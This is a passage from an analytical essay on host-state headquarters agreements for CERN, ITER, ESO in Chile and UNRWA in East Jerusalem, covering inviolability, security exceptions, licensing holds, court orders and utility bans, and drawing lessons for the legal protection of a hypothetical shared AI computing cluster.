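The rules on who commands an emergency response probably took longer to negotiate. CERN directs operations on its own site unless it says it cannot, or unless the host believes the emergency threatens its security. The host may also take over for any other reason, as long as it informs CERN. Once in charge, the host must consult CERN about its methods, especially their possible effects on the installations, and take CERN's opinion into account. CERN can therefore lose control of a tunnel for the length of an emergency, and the treaty sets no deadline for the host to return it.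 Since 2019, an amendment to the 1965 convention has allowed each country's rescue teams to cross to the other's part of the site.

These terms would need more careful drafting for an AI cluster, because someone who entered a server hall during a rescue might copy model weights. A fire crew in an accelerator tunnel cannot take away the physics results, which CERN publishes anyway.

### The security clause

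Article 26 contains the broadest exception in the 1955 agreement. Under its first paragraph, nothing in the agreement affects the Federal Council's right to take "toutes les précautions utiles" (all useful precautions) in the interest of Switzerland's security. If the Federal Council finds it necessary to use this right, the second paragraph requires it to contact CERN as quickly as circumstances permit to agree on the measures needed to protect CERN's interests. CERN must also cooperate to prevent its work from harming Swiss security.

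The second paragraph protects CERN less than it may seem to. In Vienna, Austria and the IAEA must agree on the actual security measures, whereas Switzerland and CERN have to agree only on how to protect CERN's interests while Switzerland takes its precautions. Article 15 of the Protocol constrains the state even less, since it also covers measures for public order and excuses the state from contacting CERN where that is not practicable. The French agreement has a similar reservation in Article XXII, and Taittinger's summary of it mentions no duty to consult.

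Under this clause, the Federal Council could arguably send federal police into CERN's computer centre if it became convinced that the computers held something dangerous to Switzerland. Article 3 forbids such entry, but the clause's phrase "nothing in the agreement" covers Article 3 too. The precautions need only be useful, and the Federal Council itself decides when they are called for. Dikker Hupkes accepts that a clause like this technically allows a host to override the inviolability promised in the same document.

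On that reading, Article 3 still keeps out the officials an organization meets most often. The reserved right belongs to the Federal Council, so the canton of Geneva, the courts, bailiffs and tax inspectors cannot use it, and it does not cover an ordinary criminal investigation. But the protection would fail when the national government most wanted to enter, which is the case the owners of an AI cluster would worry about.

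Several points in the text support a narrower reading. A *precaution* prevents harm, and a government that takes over a machine for its own use is hard to describe as preventing anything. Under Article 22, the purpose of the immunities is to let CERN function freely "en toute circonstance" (in all circumstances), which would mean little if the immunities lapsed in a crisis. Article 28 contains no exception for security disputes, so CERN could ask the tribunal whether a measure was a precaution. The duty of good faith between host and organization would also rule out a security claim that was only a pretext.

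The parties' later 2010 radiation agreement preserves Article 26 and gives a request to CERN to suspend its operations as an example of the measures the hosts may take. This also suggests that the hosts did not think Article 26 let them shut the machines down by force, but it is not conclusive because the agreement does not limit them to that example.

Dikker Hupkes objects to such clauses altogether. He argues that national security can mean almost anything and that its meaning shifts with politics, so the organization can never be sure what it has been promised. He calls the clauses an anomaly, although Switzerland has also agreed to one with the International Labour Organization, and Canada has one with the UN's civil aviation body. A Council of Europe committee disagreed, saying that hosts should keep the right but should in principle consult the organization and respect its interests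 when they use it. E. Zoller argued in 1989 for a security exception for the United States as host of the UN.

The narrower reading is convincing for requisition or a long occupation, but weak for a single search, which a government could plausibly call a precaution. It also depends on a tribunal that would sit after the event. The IAEA's agreement suspends a disputed Austrian law during arbitration, but nothing in the 1955 agreement suspends a disputed Swiss measure, so the police would have read the files by the time CERN won.

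### Two years' notice

Switzerland can end its agreement with CERN by following the steps in Article 30, whereas Austria cannot end its agreement with the IAEA alone. Either side may ask to revise the CERN agreement, and the two must then consult. If the talks fail, either may end the agreement on two years' notice. The article does not require a reason or a minimum length of negotiation. The 1965 convention between France and Switzerland would end on the same day, along with its rules for police and inspectors who cross the border. The other agreements, on radiation and rescue, can end separately, the first on three years' notice and the second on one year's notice after consultation.

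Two years' notice is long enough to move an office, but CERN could never move its tunnels, so the threat of notice would give Switzerland an advantage in any talks about new terms. Switzerland has reasons not to make that threat. It would remain a member of CERN under the founding convention, which fixes the seat in Geneva, and damage to the laboratory would hurt Swiss researchers and the regional economy. But these are reasons of self-interest, and a future government might weigh them differently.

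After the notice ran out, CERN could still claim inviolable premises under customary law, although Switzerland might dispute how far that protection goes. CERN's position would be much stronger if Switzerland had joined the Protocol, because its guarantee of inviolability would continue after the 1955 agreement ended, until Switzerland left the Protocol too. Only CERN and Switzerland can start an arbitration under the 1955 agreement, whereas Article 17 of the Protocol lets any party bring a case against another. Germany, for example, could then take Switzerland to a tribunal over a raid on the laboratory, even if the Director-General had been persuaded to keep quiet.

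## ITER under French nuclear inspectors

Seven partners are building ITER, an experimental reactor at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France, to find out whether fusing hydrogen nuclei could become a practical source of energy. The project's buildings are inviolable, but French nuclear law applies inside them and French inspectors may arrive unannounced. The regulator can also forbid the next stage of construction, as it did by letter in January 2022, whereas the regulators who visit CERN can only ask for changes.

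### A host that did not sign the treaty

ITER's partners are Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe pays 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the others 9.1 per cent each, according to ITER's safety report for 2025 (2026). The founding treaty, the Official Journal's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), makes Euratom "the Host Party" and France "the Host State". France is not a party to the treaty and has no seat of its own on ITER's Council, where the partners vote. Euratom must provide the site, a duty the European Commission passed on to the CEA, France's atomic energy commission.

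Article 12 of the treaty promises ITER immunities in the territory of each member. But Grammatico-Vidal, then the chief legal adviser of the French agency for the project, explains in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that it was unclear whether Euratom's signature alone could commit France to them. French courts disregard immunities that have not properly entered French law, so a judge in Marseille might have let a creditor seize ITER's bank account. France and ITER solved the problem with a headquarters agreement, which they signed on 7 November 2007 and which took effect in April 2008. Other groups of states could face the same problem if a regional body signs for its members, so the host state has to be bound itself, because it controls the local police.

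France cannot end this agreement by giving notice, whereas Switzerland could end its agreement with CERN that way. The agreement lasts as long as the founding treaty, which has an initial term of 35 years that the Council can extend by up to ten. Every partner except the Host Party has been free to withdraw since the treaty's tenth year.

### Consent in advance

The text of the headquarters agreement is in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord* (2008), the bill to approve it. Article 3 begins with the usual provision that ITER's buildings, premises, archives and documents are inviolable wherever they are. The rest of the article sets out how French inspectors gain access.

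The French authorities draw up periodic inspection programmes in agreement with ITER's Director-General. Each programme sets a minimum and a maximum number of visits, including unannounced ones. For nuclear safety, the agreement set the range at five to ten visits a year and allowed the authorities to propose a different range after the first year. The Director-General is deemed to have consented to every visit under an agreed programme, so an inspector who arrives unannounced enters with consent, even if the Director-General would have preferred another day.

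The maximum does not apply to visits that the Director-General requests, or to visits that follow an "anomaly" found by the French authorities, a term the agreement does not define. Consent to these follow-up visits is presumed until the authorities and the Director-General agree that ITER has carried out all the corrective measures, so inspectors who are not satisfied can keep coming back. Under the annex to the agreement, ITER must also report safety incidents without delay, and French officials may take their own samples to check compliance.

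Other officials, such as detectives and tax inspectors, still need prior consent from the Director-General or his delegate. Consent is otherwise presumed only for a fire or a similar event that threatens public safety or needs immediate action. The Director-General could also refuse to agree to an inspection programme, and routine visits would then lack advance consent. But ITER must obey French safety law with or without a programme, and the penalties for breaking that law are worse than an inspection.

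In practice the visits are technical. On 24 November 2022, for example, inspectors from ASN, the nuclear regulator, examined the design of a system for removing tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) from water and the discs meant to burst if pressure builds up in the reactor. They toured the assembly hall and the reactor building and found what they checked satisfactory overall. Inspectors send their findings to the Director-General in writing, as observations or requests. ITER must then make any required corrections and notify the authorities.

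Labour inspectors have a separate protocol, which the French parliament approved in 2010. They have a lot to inspect, because ITER employed only 1,311 of the roughly 6,000 people who worked on the site in 2025. Grammatico-Vidal points out that the immunities belong to the organization and to certain people, not to a geographical area, so a welder who works for a contractor is under ordinary French law even inside an inviolable building.

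### What France may not take, and what it may stop

Article 4 protects ITER's property, wherever it is, from requisition, confiscation, expropriation and sequestration (placing it in custody during a dispute). The exceptions are a waiver by ITER, claims over road accidents and the enforcement of certain arbitration awards. Unlike the UN's 1946 Convention, Article 4 does not mention searches or "any other form of interference". This matters little on the site, since the police cannot enter without consent, but a magnet in a supplier's workshop would have less protection against a search than one in ITER's hall.

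Only the Council can waive ITER's immunity, and its vote must be unanimous. Russia, China, the United States or Euratom could each block a waiver that France wanted. But admitting an official to the site does not waive immunity, and inspectors can enter without a vote because the partners accepted the system of advance consent when the Council's predecessors and France settled the agreement.

The most important limit on all these protections is Article 16, under which none of the immunities reduces ITER's duty to comply with French law on public health, workplace safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear substances, the environment and protection against malicious acts. Article 14 of the founding treaty contains the same duty. The other partners cannot remove it by vote, because Council decisions on these subjects need Euratom's agreement.

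Neither text freezes French law as it stood in 2006 or 2007, so the French parliament can change the rules that ITER has to meet without asking the Chinese or US government. Under the annex to the headquarters agreement, France pays the difference if a new French law raises the cost of dismantling the reactor, unless the law simply follows a change in international standards. The agreement contains no similar rule for the far larger cost of building and running the reactor.

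Article 12 of the annex sets out what happens if ITER and France disagree about whether ITER is obeying these laws:

1. The French authorities notify ITER of the corrective measures they consider necessary.
2. If the two sides find no solution by a set deadline, the authorities may take or impose any interim measure. In an urgent case they may order ITER to suspend operation.
3. If the danger is serious and imminent, they may do all this at once.

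During a dispute, the French order prevails at ITER, whereas the IAEA's own rule prevails in Vienna. Article 19 allows either side to demand arbitration, but the parties have to work out the procedure after the dispute has started, which could take a long time if one of them preferred delay.

ITER might object that Article 4 also gives it immunity from provisional administrative measures. The objection would probably fail, because the annex is an integral part of the agreement, and the annex's power to suspend operation would be meaningless if Article 4 cancelled it. Article 16 also supports this conclusion.

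Unlike Switzerland's agreement with CERN, the ITER agreement has no general clause letting the host state take any precaution it finds useful for its security, but France kept the right to enforce a long list of laws. This is better for the partners, because a French minister would have to base an order on one of the listed subjects and could not simply invoke national security. However, one of those subjects, "protection against malicious acts", is broad, and the annex lets French authorities verify that ITER complies with it.

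### The letter of January 2022

The French government licensed the construction of ITER by decree in November 2012. A year later, ASN added a hold point, which barred ITER from starting to assemble the reactor's equipment inside the cryostat, the huge steel container that surrounds the reactor, until ASN agreed. ITER asked for that agreement on 1 February 2021. On 25 January 2022, ASN's *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022) refused it for the time being.

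The letter listed seven shortcomings, four of them about radiation. ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its lifetime than the maximum its design had to allow for. Its radiation maps did not properly account for materials that would gradually become radioactive. It had not finished designing the shielding, and the amount of radioactive material that could escape in an accident was uncertain.

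The other three were about the reactor's supporting structure and its vacuum vessel. The reactor stands on a concrete slab that must also carry its heavy shielding. ITER's model of the structure left out recent design changes and known defects, including places where the slab had come away from its earthquake supports. It also omitted some extreme loads, such as a severe earthquake. The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber where fusion will take place, had the wrong dimensions. ASN could not be sure that ITER's planned methods of welding them together and checking the welds would work.

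In 2014 ASN allowed ITER to pour the slab on the understanding that ITER would verify the loads before installing the equipment. In 2022 ASN concluded that ITER had not yet done so. It urged ITER to avoid hard-to-reverse steps on the faulty sections and advised a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts. ITER could then submit a new file with the final design and complete proofs.

ITER gave a milder account. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), then head of ITER's safety and quality department, described hold points as customary and wrote that ASN had "requested some further clarifications". He hoped to provide the key answers by mid-year. ASN had demanded a finished design and a new file, which was clearly more than a request for clarification. But Perrier was right that the hold had not yet delayed assembly, because it applied to welding the first two sections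 together, which was still months away.

### More than four years on hold

The hold did not prevent ITER from lowering the first section into the reactor pit in May 2022, because a crane could lift it out again. ITER had to lift it out in 2023, according to ASN's report for that year. It had found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, the silver-coated panels that insulate the magnets. According to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, the Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, said that the module would have to come apart to repair the pipes. ITER would therefore have lost time even if ASN had approved everything in January 2022, and the repairs would probably have been harder if it had already welded the sections together.

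In 2024 ITER presented a new plan. It replaced the reactor's beryllium lining with tungsten and divided the experiments into phases, starting with ordinary hydrogen, which does not make the plant radioactive. The plan also affected the licence. According to the regulator, called ASNR since 2025, ITER had difficulty proving that the reactor would be safe over its whole life. ITER therefore proposed to prove this in stages, using what it learns in one phase to support the safety case for the next.

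ITER had three of the vessel's nine sections in the pit by the end of 2025, but ASNR still required authorization before ITER could assemble the vessel. ITER planned to apply in 2026. ASNR carried out five inspections in 2025, the minimum under the 2007 agreement. It reported that ITER had still not finished reorganizing its safety staff and was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many technical changes. ITER's own report describes its dialogue with ASNR as constructive.

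The regulator then made a major concession by removing ITER's vacuum vessel from the category of nuclear pressure equipment (ASNR, 2026). That category comes from ordinary nuclear power stations, where pressure is the main load (*ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, Nuclear News, 2026), and ASNR accepted that the main forces on ITER's vessel are electromagnetic. In return, ITER must list within twelve months the requirements that each part of the vessel must meet, and include the list in its answers under the 2013 hold point.

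That last condition shows that the hold was still in force in 2026, more than four years after the letter. ITER has kept working as far as the hold allows, and on 28 July 2026 it placed the sixth of the nine sections in the pit. In June the Council welcomed the exemption because it saves time and money, and praised the transparency of the exchanges with ASNR (ITER, 2026). According to CEA (2026), the next task is to defend before ASNR the methods ITER plans to use to inspect the vessel once it is running.

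### Stopping a site without seizing it

In 2022 ASN withheld an approval that ITER was obliged to obtain. It did not need to enter the site, and it took nothing from ITER, so the ban on requisition was irrelevant. If French police had occupied the assembly hall, France would have broken Article 3, and ITER could have demanded that they leave. ITER had no comparable complaint about ASN's letter, because its founding treaty required it to obey French licensing law.

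Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the operator, which has to show that its plans are safe, whereas a government that seizes a site has to find a legal excuse for doing so. The regulator can stop the work by remaining unconvinced. If it did so in bad faith, ITER could argue in arbitration that France was misusing its safety law, but the arbitrators would have to decide whether engineers' doubts about a concrete slab were sincere. The real shortcomings in the 2022 file would have made that case very weak.

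Nothing suggests that France used the hold for political ends. ASN was legally independent of the government, and France had strong reasons to want the reactor finished. Claude Birraux, who reported on the headquarters agreement to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee in 2008, put the French investment at 871.5 million euros, or more than a billion including the school and roads France was building for the project. The case is still evidence of how much control licensing gives a host. A less friendly government could appoint a more compliant regulator and write stricter laws, and so halt work without breaching the agreement.

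France can stop ITER's experiments by refusing a licence, but it cannot run them, and the refusal does not give it the machine or the data. This limit would be important to the owners of a shared AI cluster, because a host that used its permits in the same way could halt the training of a model but would not obtain the model weights. The partners would still lose the use of a very expensive facility, perhaps when they most needed it.

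When the project ends, ITER must give France its facilities, including the reactor, and a fund to pay for dismantling them. After the handover, France will still be bound by the treaty's rules on peaceful use and must report to the partners on the dismantling. The partners in a computing project would need to decide in advance who keeps the chips and who deletes the weights.

### The case for letting the host inspect

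The simplest defence of this arrangement is that ITER will pose dangers an office does not, because it will use large quantities of tritium and its neutrons will make the surrounding materials radioactive. The people at risk live in France, and they can vote for the government that is supposed to protect them but not for ITER's Council.

They would also find it hard to sue. ITER is immune from legal process, and when Grammatico-Vidal examined the question in 2009, the Paris Convention, the main European treaty on compensation for nuclear accidents, did not cover fusion. The founding treaty obliges ITER to compensate for damage where the law makes it liable, but does not waive its immunity. If the cost exceeded ITER's budget and insurance, the Council would have to vote unanimously for more money. The neighbours of the IAEA's laboratories in Seibersdorf are better protected, because they can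 sue the insurer directly. Such uncertainty about compensation strengthens the case for letting an outside body check the plant before an accident happens.

Birraux defended the bargain on more general grounds, writing that France grants privileges to any international organization on its soil only in return for strict obligations. He wrote that ITER is inspected at least five times a year because it is both a scientific experiment and a nuclear reactor. France also has to dismantle the reactor and deal with its waste, so it has a legitimate interest in how ITER builds it.

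The objection is that the host country in effect regulates a plant that belongs to all the partners. ITER describes its immunities as a way to avoid pressure or control by any member or government, and a host can obviously use its licence to apply pressure. CERN's arrangement with France and Switzerland avoids this because CERN writes its own safety rules. But CERN's regulators could not have done what ASN did in 2022. ASN found serious gaps in a file that ITER had considered good enough to submit, and a regulator that could only ask for a new file would probably not have got one.

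A compromise would let the host's regulator inspect and stop dangerous work immediately, but refer a prolonged refusal of permission to a panel of experts chosen by all the partners. The 2007 agreement provides for general arbitration but not for such a panel. France would have found one hard to accept, because outsiders could have overruled its regulator on the safety of a nuclear plant in Provence.

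## The European Southern Observatory in Chile

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) runs telescopes in Chile's Atacama Desert for 16 European member states. In the 1990s Chilean judges twice ordered builders to stop work on its largest telescope, even though Chile's foreign ministry agreed that ESO was immune from such orders. Chile's government and courts disagreed about what a headquarters agreement required, a risk that did not arise at CERN or ITER.

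### Why the telescopes are in Chile

Belgium, France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden founded ESO in 1962 to study the southern sky. It first tested sites in South Africa, but the results from Chile were better, according to Europhysics News (1970). Construction in Chile began in 1964. The first observatory was on La Silla, a mountain about 600 km north of Santiago. ESO acquired some 825 square kilometres around it to keep away dust and light from future mines, roads and towns.

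Chile and ESO signed their agreement in November 1963. Article IV gives ESO the same immunities that Chile granted the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America in 1953. Under the 1953 agreement, the commission's headquarters are inviolable, and its property has the same protection as UN property under the 1946 Convention, including immunity from court proceedings. There is no exception for fires and no general security clause. But Chile did not promise police protection or electricity, both of which Austria promised the IAEA.

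The 1953 agreement defines the headquarters as the premises the organization occupies, and its property as anything it owns, holds or administers. ESO's protection therefore did not depend on owning the land under its telescopes.

### A claim to the mountain

In 1987 ESO decided to build the Very Large Telescope (VLT), a set of four telescopes with mirrors 8.2 metres across. ESO's tests found more clear nights and steadier air on Cerro Paranal, a mountain 130 km south of Antofagasta, than on a mountain it already owned near La Silla. In 1988 Chile's military government donated 725 square kilometres around Paranal, on condition that ESO commit to the project within five years. ESO did so in 1990, and excavation began in 1992.

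In 1993 the descendants of Juan José Latorre, a nineteenth-century admiral, sued the Chilean state and ESO. They claimed the state had given the admiral part of the land for his war service, and they wanted it back, with damages. The claim covered only about 22 square kilometres, but it included the peak.

The state had registered the land in its own name in 1977. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the heirs argued the law the state relied on should have exempted private property. Two companies filed similar suits. According to Down To Earth's *Chile* (1995), the claimants' lawyers valued the land at 5 million dollars, about one per cent of the cost of the telescope.

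ESO invoked its immunity and refused to take part in the case. In *"Clouds" Above Paranal* (1994), ESO called the dispute an internal Chilean matter and wrote that it would settle any consequences for its site with the government under international law. This was a sound reading of the treaty, and it meant that even if the family won, it probably could not recover the mountain and would have to accept compensation from the state.

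### Court orders at Paranal

In March 1994 the family instead asked the judge in Taltal, the nearest town, to stop ESO's building contractor from doing new work. On 23 March the judge came to Paranal and shut down the contractor's operations. The 1963 agreement gave the contractor no immunity of its own, so the order stopped work on ESO's telescope even though it was directed only at the contractor. The judge revoked the order on 15 April, the same day that ambassadors of the member states met Chilean ministers about the case. Companies would probably build and maintain a shared AI cluster too, so its headquarters agreement should extend immunity to contractors' work on the site.

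Five days later the Supreme Court refused, by ten votes to four, to send a special judge to the region. ESO took this as a sign that the courts had come to accept its status. But on 30 January 1995 a chamber of the Supreme Court issued a preliminary decision that, according to ESO (1995), "may be interpreted as ordering to stop the construction".

The government supported ESO. In a memorandum of 20 February, the foreign ministry concluded that ESO's immunity was absolute (quoted in *Legal Rules Applying to Observatories Installed or to Be Installed in Chile*, legal notes from the US radio observatory NRAO). Many courts let people sue a foreign state over its commercial dealings but not its sovereign acts. The ministry argued that this distinction does not apply to international organizations, because they have to operate on some state's territory and their immunities are their only protection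 there. The ministry officially informed the Supreme Court of this view.

On 20 March a court in Antofagasta nevertheless ordered a halt to the works, and on 28 March the Supreme Court decided to enforce the order. An official was to record the state of the buildings, so that anything ESO added later could be demolished at its expense. According to ESO's *Violation of International Law on Paranal* (1995), a court official arrived on 30 March with Carabineros, Chile's national police, and forced an entry despite a warning that this violated ESO's status. This is one party's account, and ESO's later photo caption, *Caso Paranal* (2013), is milder, stating only that the authorities had "tried to enter".

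If officials did force their way in, Chile very probably broke the agreement. The 1953 clause explicitly covers judicial action, and Article XI of the 1963 agreement makes the government ultimately responsible for every Chilean authority's obligations to ESO. The judges' best defence would have been that the 1963 agreement covered a single observatory. Only an exchange of diplomatic notes in 1983 and 1984 had extended the immunities to new sites, and a court might doubt that such notes were binding on it.

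The government's support did not keep the police out, because the officials were carrying out a court order. The owners of an AI cluster could reduce this risk by requiring the host to pass a law that binds judges to the foreign ministry's certificate of immunity. ESO had a right to arbitration under Article X, but arbitrators could not have stopped the police that afternoon. The threat of leaving gave ESO more influence. It told the government that respect for its immunities was vital to the VLT and to its continued presence in Chile.

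### Workers without a labour court

ESO's immunity also affected its Chilean employees, who worked under ESO's own staff rules. According to the NRAO notes, they had neither the privileges of ESO's foreign officials nor the protection of labour law, much like the local staff of an embassy. If ESO dismissed a Chilean technician, the technician could not force it to appear before a Chilean judge.

Neither the 1953 nor the 1963 agreement obliged ESO to offer another way of settling such disputes, whereas section 50 of Austria's agreement obliges the IAEA to do so. The protocol on immunities that ESO's members signed in 1974 required an arbitration clause in ESO's written contracts, except those with staff.

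The arrangement was also open to wider criticism because ESO held about 1,550 square kilometres of the country, while Chilean astronomers had no guaranteed time on its telescopes. *Astronomy as Scientific Extractivism* (2026), a journal article on press coverage of the Paranal dispute, describes astronomy with a term that critics mostly use for foreign mining.

The case for immunity is that delay is expensive, so anyone who can stop the work can demand a lot to let it continue. By February 1995 ESO had committed about 70 per cent of the VLT's estimated cost of 570 million German marks. ESO's eight member states had accepted the land in good faith and had reason to object when a local judge stopped the project over a dispute between Chile and its citizens.

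The argument against ESO's immunity is that it protected the project by harming other people. The heirs may have lost land that the state had no right to give away, and the workers lost protections that other Chilean employees had. The workers had the stronger case because they had nobody else to sue in a dispute with ESO, whereas the heirs could still sue the state, which had caused their problem.

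### What the supplementary agreement changed

Chile and ESO signed a supplementary agreement on 18 April 1995, less than three weeks after the police came to Paranal. Negotiators had already initialled a draft in late 1994, so the police entry did not produce the terms, though it may have hastened the signing. The Chilean Senate approved the agreement in September 1996, and it took effect that December.

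| Subject | Before | Under the 1995 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the immunities apply | La Silla, and new sites only through diplomatic notes | All present and future ESO property in Chile |
| Notice to end the agreement | Twelve months | Three years, and Chile must compensate ESO for its buildings if Chile is responsible for the termination |
| Rules for local staff | ESO's own | ESO's own, but in line with the main principles of Chilean labour law, including unions and collective bargaining |
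| Labour disputes | No outside forum required | An international arbitration tribunal, if internal appeals fail and the International Labour Organization's tribunal has no jurisdiction |
| Observing time for Chileans | No guaranteed share | Up to 10 per cent on every ESO telescope |

The labour terms were a compromise that gave workers an outside forum without exposing ESO to Chilean courts. Chilean labour law still did not apply directly, but ESO could no longer change the part of its staff rules that reflected that law without the government's consent. The government and ESO each choose one member of the arbitration tribunal, and those two choose the third, so the employee chooses none of them. If ESO failed to name its member, nobody else could do so, as under the IAEA's and CERN's arbitration clauses.

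Chilean astronomers did better. They can compete for time on the same terms as astronomers from member states, and the reserved share is available to them however strong the competition, provided their proposals are good enough. That share is 10 per cent of the time on the VLT, which ESO calculated is equal to 40 per cent of the time on one of the VLT's four main telescopes. At least half of it must go to joint projects with astronomers from member states. For the Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), which ESO is building on nearby Cerro Armazones, a 2011 agreement raised that minimum to three quarters.

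The supplementary agreement did not decide who had owned the peak. In a joint statement on the day of the signing, published by ESO (1995), the government assured ESO only that it would try to reach a definitive solution as quickly as possible. Article Five of the agreement obliges the government only to make all efforts "within its competence" to ensure ESO's peaceful possession of its property, and a government could argue that the decisions of independent judges lie outside its competence. ESO finished the VLT and still operates it, but the agreement would not necessarily prevent another court order like the one of 1995.

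### The hydrogen plant next door

On 24 December 2024, AES Andes, the Chilean subsidiary of a US power company, applied for environmental approval of an industrial complex called INNA. The site was 5 to 11 km from the Paranal telescopes, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *European Southern Observatory denounces industrial megaproject threatening Chile's Paranal* (2025). The company planned to spend 10 billion dollars on the 3,000-hectare complex, which would use solar and wind power to make hydrogen and ammonia.

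ESO's technical analysis in 2025 forecast "serious and irreversible" damage, as ABC Color's *Observatorio Europeo Austral saluda suspensión de megaproyecto industrial cerca de Paranal* (2026) reported. ESO expected the worst effects to come from light pollution, tiny vibrations, dust and more turbulent air, which would also have affected the ELT and the planned southern site of CTAO, a gamma-ray observatory. ESO's representative in Chile told CNN Chile that the telescopes could not have kept operating. ESO had the most to lose, and nobody can now check its forecasts against a finished plant, but it did not oppose the project as such. Its Director General, Xavier Barcons, said that such plants are fully compatible with observatories if they are far enough away.

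The 1963 agreement offered almost no protection against a neighbour like INNA, because its bans on entry and on interference with ESO's property restrict the state, not private companies. ESO could have argued that a permit for INNA was administrative interference, but that reading would have been strained, since the permit would not have applied to any of ESO's property.

The later agreements deal with neighbouring land in three ways:

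- **Mining.** A 1966 agreement bans mining in a defined area around La Silla unless Chile's head of state authorizes it. It does not cover Paranal or other industries, and it leaves older mining rights intact.
- **Environmental quality.** Article Eight of the 1995 agreement obliges both sides to take "all necessary measures within their competence" to protect the astronomical quality of ESO's sites. A joint committee makes recommendations, with special attention to light, dust and mining. The article sets no minimum distance and gives ESO no veto.
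- **Land.** In 2011 Chile agreed to give ESO 189 square kilometres around Cerro Armazones, and a free 50-year concession over another 362 to safeguard the ELT.

Article Eight gave ESO a respectable argument that Chile had to refuse the permit for INNA or move the plant. If Chile had approved the plant, ESO could have taken Chile to arbitration, but not the developer, AES Andes, with which it had no agreement. AES Andes might have finished much of the plant before the arbitrators ruled, because nothing in ESO's agreement with Chile suspends a disputed permit.

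The question never reached arbitrators. AES Andes announced on 23 January 2026 that it was abandoning INNA, and CNN Chile's *AES Andes retiró de evaluación el proyecto INNA* (2026) reported on 12 February that the company had withdrawn the project from environmental assessment. AES Andes said it wanted to concentrate on renewable energy and storage, according to Swissinfo's *El observatorio astronómico ESO celebra la cancelación de un proyecto de hidrógeno*. The Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics, in *Paranal*, credited the astronomers' protest. The company's change of priorities and the protest may both have played a part.

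MeteoWeb's *AES Andes annuncia la cancellazione di INNA* (2026) reported that ESO has since called for clear protective rules around observatories. The land ESO controls is still its most reliable protection, but it did not extend far enough to keep INNA's proposed site at a safe distance. The owners of an AI cluster would worry less about dust than about a neighbour that competed for the same electricity and cooling water, or that housed listening equipment. They would need to buy the surrounding land or write specific limits on its use into the headquarters agreement before construction began.

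## UNRWA in East Jerusalem

Israel wants UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, to leave Jerusalem, whereas Chile's government wanted ESO to stay even while Chilean courts were stopping its building work. Since January 2025 Israel has forced UNRWA out of its headquarters in the east of the city, sent in bulldozers and taken over a training centre. The UN's 1946 Convention, which Israel joined in 1949 without reservation, makes UN premises inviolable. In October 2025 the ICJ advised that Israel must respect that rule at UNRWA's premises, but most of the seizures came after the opinion.

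### What UNRWA had instead of a headquarters agreement

The UN General Assembly created UNRWA in 1949 to help people displaced by the first Arab-Israeli war. The agency is part of the UN, so the 1946 Convention applies to it directly. Before October 2023 it had more than 17,000 staff in the occupied Palestinian territory and ran almost 400 schools, according to the International Court of Justice's opinion *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025).

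UNRWA's closest equivalent to a headquarters agreement was an exchange of letters with Israel on 14 June 1967, days after Israel captured East Jerusalem, the West Bank and Gaza. Israel promised to protect the agency's staff, installations and property, and accepted that the 1946 Convention would govern their relations. The letters were to apply only until replaced or cancelled.

Israel considers all of Jerusalem its own territory. The UN considers East Jerusalem occupied, and in 1980 the Security Council declared Israel's claim to it "null and void". Most of the legal arguments over UNRWA's buildings depend on this disagreement.

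### The laws of 2024 and 2025

The dispute over the headquarters began over land. The compound covered about 36 dunams (8.9 acres) in Sheikh Jarrah, in an area that Israelis call Ma'alot Dafna. In May 2024 the Israel Land Authority ordered UNRWA to leave within 30 days, according to JNS's *Work begins to convert former UNRWA HQ into IDF site* (2026). The authority claimed the agency was using state land without its consent and demanded 27 million shekels (about 7 million dollars) in back payments.

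On 28 October 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed two laws. The first ended the 1967 arrangement, which it described as an invitation, and forbade government authorities and anyone else performing public duties to have any contact with UNRWA. The second barred the agency from running an office, providing services or carrying out any other activity in Israel's "sovereign territory". Israel applies its law to East Jerusalem, so the second law covered the headquarters. In a letter to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu the same day, which Al Majalla (2024) published, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of devastating consequences for the refugees.

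On 24 January 2025 Israel gave UNRWA six days to leave its premises in East Jerusalem. Both laws took effect on 30 January, and the agency evacuated the compound. According to UNRWA, Israel also expelled its international staff from the West Bank and barred them from Gaza.

The ban on contact caused much of the damage, because an organization needs the host's officials for visas, permits and customs clearance, and Israeli officials could no longer legally answer UNRWA's letters. The ban also made it harder to deal with Israel's complaints. Section 21 of the 1946 Convention requires the UN to cooperate with a member's authorities to prevent abuse of immunities, but Israel could now talk only to other parts of the UN, not to the agency that employed the suspects.

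### Cutting off water, electricity and banks

On 29 December 2025 the Knesset amended the legislation. Arab News' *UN could take Israel to top court* reported that the amendments ban the supply of electricity, water, telecommunications and banking services to UNRWA. They also allow the authorities to take possession of land and facilities that the agency uses.

A ban on services can force an agency out of its building without anyone entering it. Staff can rely on a generator and a water tank for a while, but a clinic that cannot keep its vaccines cold will eventually close, and an agency without a bank account cannot easily pay its doctors.

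It is less clear that the 1946 Convention forbids this than that it forbids entry. The Convention has no clause like the one in the IAEA's agreement that obliges Austria to use its powers to secure electricity and water, so Israel could argue that it has never promised to supply UNRWA with anything. The counterargument is that section 3 protects UN property from "any other form of interference", including legislative action, and a law that denies one customer what all its neighbours can buy is hard to describe as anything but interference. Before the Knesset passed the amendments, the ICJ had concluded that Israel must refrain from "any interference" with the UN's performance of its functions. Guterres told Israel that the amendments violated international law and the UN Charter.

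The owners of a shared AI cluster should probably fear a law like this more than a police raid, because the cluster would stop working as soon as its utilities failed. Its headquarters agreement would need to bind the host's parliament as well as its ministries, and require the host to let private utilities and banks serve the site.

### Entry, demolition and new buildings

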